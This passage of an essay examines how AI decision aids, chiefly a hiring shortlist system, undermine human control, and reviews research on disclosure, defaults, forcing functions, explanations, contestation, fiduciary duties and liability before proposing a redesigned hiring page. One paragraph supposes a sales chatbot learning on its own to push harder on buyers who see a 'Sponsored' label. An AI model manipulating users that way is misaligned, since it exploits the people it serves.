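Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person giving advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 study using jars of coins. One participant saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, with advice from another who could examine it closely. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

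Advisers who earned more from high guesses exaggerated their suggestions, and when the guessers knew about this incentive, the average suggestion rose by about another four dollars. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than they would have without the disclosure. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel entitled to give biased advice once the other person has had fair warning.

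The same researchers found evidence for both reasons in further experiments in 2011. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. Steffel and colleagues cite this work to argue that people who learn of a conflict of interest may have nothing to compare the advice with, so they can't judge how much the conflict matters.

These results don't mean that disclosure always makes advice worse. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest tended to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. The coin-jar advisers couldn't turn theirs down, because the experimenters set their pay.

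A company that has added a "Sponsored" label could feel entitled to instruct its chatbot to sell harder. A system that learns from sales could also learn on its own to use stronger persuasion on buyers who see the label. This couldn't happen in the British experiment, because the chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen. A commercial chatbot might have that information, so disclosing its aim could protect people less than the experiment suggests.

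### Disclosure to auditors, competitors and courts

All these experiments measure how disclosure affects the person who reads it before choosing. Defenders of disclosure can reply that the same information also helps people who have more time, expertise or power than the user. The European Commission makes this argument for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which it says benefit groups including regulators, independent researchers, civil society organisations and the media.

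The reply is most convincing for omissions, where notifying the user helps least. A manager who learns that the system removed six applicants can do little with that information, but an auditor who has it for 1,000 vacancies can count how many of the removed applicants had career breaks. A rejected applicant can also learn from disclosure which criterion to challenge, which OQ couldn't learn from SCHUFA.

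A published statement also commits the company that makes it. If a designer says its system ignores career breaks and tests show otherwise, a court or regulator has a specific false claim to examine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose can mislead because it depends on what the deployer chooses to report, so they argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable.

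Competitors can also use the information. A rival designer could advertise that its system doesn't penalise career breaks, though this would win business only from employers who care. The experiments with flats suggest that at least some customers respond to motives. Tenants were less willing to deal again with the landlord who wanted a tax break, and in the other experiment they chose fewer premium upgrades after learning that the landlord wanted them to choose those upgrades.

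These readers need much more detail than a banner gives. An auditor needs the full log and the system's instructions, which would overwhelm a manager in the middle of a decision. If all of this were published, applicants would know exactly how the score works and could rewrite their CVs to suit it. A designer could reduce this problem by giving the full details to auditors and courts and only the main criteria to the public. Giving an auditor these details doesn't make the manager more responsible for a list the manager can't change.

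## Which changes in design and liability could give the person real control?

A notice leaves the hiring page unchanged, but other remedies change the page, the conditions the manager works under, or who pays when a list is wrong. All of them face the objection that if the system's rankings are more accurate than the manager's judgment, a manager with more control may appoint weaker candidates.

### Writing down preferences first

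People tend to think first of reasons to keep a default, so Steffel and colleagues tested whether writing down reasons for either option would weaken its effect. They asked 681 people to pick upgrades for an imaginary flat and told all of them how the default might influence them. Some also wrote down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. People who only read the notice chose 4.4 more upgrades, out of 14, when the upgrades were the default. Among those who also wrote down reasons, the difference was 2.4.

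In a further experiment, 390 people wrote notes either before or after choosing. Writing them beforehand weakened the default's effect but did not remove it (*d* = 0.69, compared with 1.10 for writing them afterward).

These participants could see the options while they wrote, but a manager should ideally write down the criteria before any names appear, because people can adjust their criteria to fit a favourite. In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose a police chief and found that they redefined the job's requirements to suit the male applicant. Committing to criteria before learning the applicants' gender removed the bias.

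This takes a few minutes per vacancy. But the manager's criteria can help the six missing applicants only if the system uses those criteria to build the list.

### Removing the tick

If the page opens with neither name ticked, the manager has to make an active choice, with no preselected option to read as a recommendation. In 2009, the economist Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported on an American company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in. Evidently, many people who stay out of a plan by default would join if they had to decide.

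Removing the tick puts almost no burden on the employer, since the manager has to click anyway. However, the order and the descriptions can still favour one applicant, and the manager still has only two names to choose from.

A "neither" button would help only if managers used it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with more than 800 people, access to AI advice cut the share of answers that withheld judgement by 30 percentage points. Raising the stakes made no significant difference. In the drone experiment, too, people rarely refused every action. A manager is more likely to use the button if it immediately produces another list.

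### Judging before the advice appears

Buçinca and colleagues popularised another approach in 2021, cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people before they accept advice automatically. Their participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing its advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it.

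When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its advice and an explanation found the right one 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time. Across all the meals, the forcing designs did no better than the explanations. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think* reports that participants disliked the forcing designs' interruptions, and that people already inclined to think things through benefited most.

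Later experiments have given less support to having people make a judgment before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, and 75% with conventional resources. The two AI arrangements did not differ significantly overall, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

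The AI's judgement also needs to be independent of the human's. When doctors judged a case first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A hiring system should therefore finalise its ranking before it receives the manager's choice.

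Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, 86 participants judged first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, which was not significantly better than when the advice appeared straight away, although they were better at resisting the wrong advice they saw. But when a participant and the system made the same mistake, no advice appeared, so nothing prompted the participant to reconsider.

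Results from professionals are no better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's figure, but on average they still moved about halfway towards it.

Having doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's output may do more for trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the story had done this.

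### Adding a second person

The approach works better when the person doesn't have to decide whether to defer to the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations using existing data from ten sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and rearrest predictions, this arrangement was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice in the usual way.

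The gain came from cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% of these cases, while the independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71%. The arrangement did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

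This approach requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The first person also loses the final say, because their judgement becomes one vote out of three. A manager might reasonably object to this, although the first person still casts their own vote.

### Adjusting the weights and seeing who was rejected

A manager who can change how much each criterion counts has some control over the filter as well as the final choice. Suppose the system scores applicants out of ten on a job test and on unbroken work experience, and the other five applicants score poorly on both.

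| Applicant | Unbroken experience | Job test | Score with equal weights | Score with 20% on experience and 80% on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| C, with a career break | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

With equal weights, the manager sees A and B. C makes the list once the weight on unbroken experience falls below 40%. *Self++* proposes this kind of adjustment but doesn't test it. In related research, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Limiting them to small adjustments hardly reduced this willingness.

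If, as that finding suggests, people are content with a small amount of control, an employer could satisfy managers with a slider that almost never changes the list. A useful test is how often moving the weights within a reasonable range adds someone new to the list. Managers could also misuse the slider by moving it until a friend appears, so they should set the weights before they see names, and the system should record any later changes.

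The page could also show the rejected applicant who would rise furthest if the system ignored one criterion. For example, it might show "Ranked sixth because of a two-year career break; would otherwise rank first." The manager could then judge whether the break matters, which is much easier than checking the whole ranking. Showing the rejected applicant with the highest score would often miss this person, because the score already counts the break against them.

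Evidence from real recruiting suggests that looking beyond the system's list can make the selection of candidates fairer. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters saw a list of AI recommendations, which they could use or skip, and could then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters working without the recommendations produced lists that were fairer between men and women than the AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

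The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Jobindex also doesn't know which candidates got the jobs. Still, its recruiters could find someone the system left out, which the hiring manager can't do.

### Do explanations reduce wrong reliance?

Explanations often make people accept more of an AI system's advice, both good and bad, when they should help people accept the good and reject the bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants also saw the system's result from each source separately.

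The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so participants couldn't use agreement to judge whether its advice was correct. They still followed the advice more when they saw that the sources agreed, and seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy mainly by getting people to follow a system that was usually right, and didn't make its mistakes easier to spot.

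Explanations work better when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations on two tasks where people can check an answer quickly: finding the shortest route through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong suggestions least with full explanations, more with partial ones and most with none.

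Another approach is to point out information the person might have that the system lacks. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people estimated sale prices more accurately when they saw this kind of explanation alongside a standard one. The standard explanation alone tended to pull their estimates towards the AI's. On the hiring page, a line such as "The system has not read the references" could be more useful than a paragraph on why the top applicant scored well.

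Sometimes withholding advice helps a person more than explaining it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) reports on cases in which a diagnostic system was wrong. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these cases correctly on their own, 53% with the system's advice, and 62% when the system withheld its uncertain predictions. But they also missed more cases of disease when predictions were withheld, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

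### Time, authority and protection for people who refuse

In a survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the study that article describes, shows that such review may achieve little.

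In that experiment, 528 people picked three of five applicants to interview, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When the system favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Previous hiring experience made no difference. When people took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, they selected applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job 13% more often, so training may help somewhat.

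Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, which is under 48 seconds per CV. That is too short to study an application properly, but the experiment didn't vary the time, so it can't show how much a longer review would help. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) concludes that a human in the process is weak evidence of control unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

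Giving the manager enough time is the most demanding of these changes. Reading all 160 applications for the twenty vacancies at five minutes each would take more than 13 hours, and the manager now has four. The manager could instead read four applications per vacancy for three minutes each, which would take exactly four hours.

Giving managers the authority to refuse a list costs the employer less, but they will rarely use it if they have to defend every refusal. The employer could let them refuse once without giving a reason, keep refusal rates out of performance reviews, and promise a new list within a day. In the agenda-setter model, such changes improve the reviewer's fallback. Some managers may refuse good lists out of prejudice, so someone other than their boss should review the pattern of refusals.

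*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm AI recommendations before these enter a patient's record. This could prompt a real check, but if the clinician has no time for one, confirming gives them no more control and only adds evidence against them.

### Letting applicants contest the list

The applicant with the career break needs to challenge the shortlist rather than the manager's final choice. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 for a right to contest AI decisions. A version for shortlists would let rejected applicants learn which criterion excluded them, correct or explain the information that led to the exclusion, and have a person compare their application with those on the shortlist. This has to happen before the employer fills the post, because an applicant who wins a challenge afterwards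 may get only an apology.

If 140 people miss out on 20 jobs and one in ten objects, the employer has 14 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take three and a half hours, almost as long as the original selection, and each vacancy stays open a few days longer. Applicants who don't suspect that the career break mattered won't object, so the right to contest a decision can't replace testing the filter.

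### A duty of loyalty

If a hiring system's maker earned a fee for every appointment, the system might preselect whichever candidate the manager would approve fastest. A duty of loyalty would forbid this. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with obligations similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a broader duty not to process data or design products in ways that go against the interests of the people who trust a company.

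The main objection, which Lina Khan and David Pozen made in 2019, is that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, so a company that makes money by steering its users can't be loyal to both groups. They also feared that a vague duty would replace stronger regulation. Legislators could partly address these concerns by banning specific conflicts of interest, such as an adviser earning more from one of the options it recommends. That rule would have stopped the chatbot in the online bookshop from promoting sponsored books.

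Loyalty helps less in hiring. The manager uses the system and the employer is the customer, so a system could serve both faithfully while treating applicants badly. Loyalty also doesn't prevent unintended harm, such as a default that ends up disadvantaging people with career breaks.

### Making whoever controls the choice pay

Liability could cover those mistakes. Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The American Medical Association's proposal for clinical AI follows similar reasoning. Under Calabresi's rule, the employer would be liable for harm from the filter, the order, the descriptions and the default, even if a manager approved the result. The employer could recover money from the designer if the fault lay in the product. This would go further than most current law, which usually requires the applicant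 to prove discrimination. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers who ran the hiring experiment, also calls for rules that cover unintentional harm.

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made the best-known case against expanding product liability in 2010. They argued that lawsuits are expensive and raise prices, and that for many products, customers and regulators already push companies towards safety. But this pressure is weak in hiring, because the customers are employers, not the applicants they reject. Employers seldom learn which strong candidates they lost, so they have little reason to complain to the designer.

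A more serious problem is that employers might go back to unaided managers, whose prejudices are harder to prove. The same liability should therefore apply to a shortlist that a clerk draws up. Managers should also stay answerable for what they could really control, or they would have less reason to read the applications.

### When the system is the better judge

More human input can make results worse. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse workers on average, judged mainly by how soon they left. The managers seem to have overruled the test because of bias or mistakes, and not only because they had information the test missed.

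*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that court staff who reviewed case files without help did worse than an AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked. When they used the assistant, they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its mistakes.

But in a study of 62 judges described in *Man and machine* (2026), some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. The better judges seemed to pick out relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the others gave weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. An employer could use its own records to identify whose overrides improve results, although it would need to follow up on some of the people it rejected.

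Berger and colleagues give a formula that helps show when human votes improve on the system. It assumes a choice between two answers, equally accurate people and independent errors. Two people and a system then beat the system alone only if the square of each person's odds of being right exceeds the system's odds. A system that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so each person needs odds better than 2 to 1, or about 67% accuracy. They need 75% against a system that is right 90% of the time, and about 91% against one that is right 99% of the time. Real errors overlap, so these figures are only a guide to how quickly the required accuracy rises as systems improve.

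Some of the apparent loss may not be real. If the test predicts who will stay longest but the manager wants someone who can train others, the manager may reasonably accept a shorter stay. A person who catches the system's mistakes about a small group may also be worth having, even if they make a few more errors elsewhere.

A real loss is easiest to accept when the person choosing also bears it. A patient can turn down the treatment with the best predicted survival because they care more about staying at home. The manager can't give the same justification, since applicants and colleagues bear most of the harm from a bad appointment. Some loss of accuracy can be justified because a person can hear an explanation that isn't reflected in the score and change the result, but not because the manager feels in charge.

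An employer should stop calling a decision human if the person can't see or recover the options that matter, has no time to examine them, is in practice expected to agree, or has been told to follow the system because tests show that their changes usually make things worse. It should then remove the "approve" button, tell applicants that software made the decision, and take full responsibility towards them. Where the law restricts automated decisions, as in the EU, the employer may have to redesign the process or give up the system.

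Responsibility can also differ between stages. With the current hiring page, the employer should be fully responsible for the six rejections, no matter how carefully the manager compares the two listed applicants.

### Rebuilding the hiring page

The redesigned page keeps the seven steps of the original decision but changes who controls each one.

| Step | Change | Who becomes responsible |
|---|---|---|
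| Defining a good hire | The manager sets criteria and weights, within limits, before seeing names | The manager for the weights, and the employer for the limits |
| Gathering information | Applicants can explain gaps, and the manager can add facts | The employer for making sure that someone reads the explanations |
| Filtering | The page shows the top two, the applicant whom a single criterion hurt most, and one of the rest at random, with a link to the other four | The employer for the size of the list, and the designer for the accuracy of the score |
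| Ranking | The four names appear in random order, without scores | The employer for keeping the scores hidden until the manager has chosen |
| Describing | Every applicant gets the same headings and similar space, with extracts from the application | The designer for slanted or false descriptions |
| Setting a default | Nothing is ticked | The employer, if it brings the tick back |
| Choosing | The manager picks one or asks for another list, and then sees the system's ranking | The manager for the comparison, and the employer for the time and freedom to make it |

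If the manager and the system choose different applicants, a colleague reads both applications without knowing which one the system chose, and decides between them. The colleague then shares responsibility for the appointment. If disagreements were as common as in Berger and colleagues' data, this would happen in four to ten of the twenty vacancies. It could happen more often, because there are four applicants to choose from here and there were only two possible answers in that study.

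Reviewing the random applicant takes three minutes per vacancy and gives the employer a regular sample of people the system would have hidden. If managers often prefer this person to the top two, the filter needs checking.

The manager now sees the applicant with the career break and can check the reason for the low score after making a first choice. If the manager still prefers someone else, they have compared the two applicants and can explain the decision. They can no longer blame the filter if they turn down every such applicant, so the redesign gives managers more responsibility as well as more control. An employer that won't pay for the four hours this takes shouldn't ask the manager to sign off on the result.
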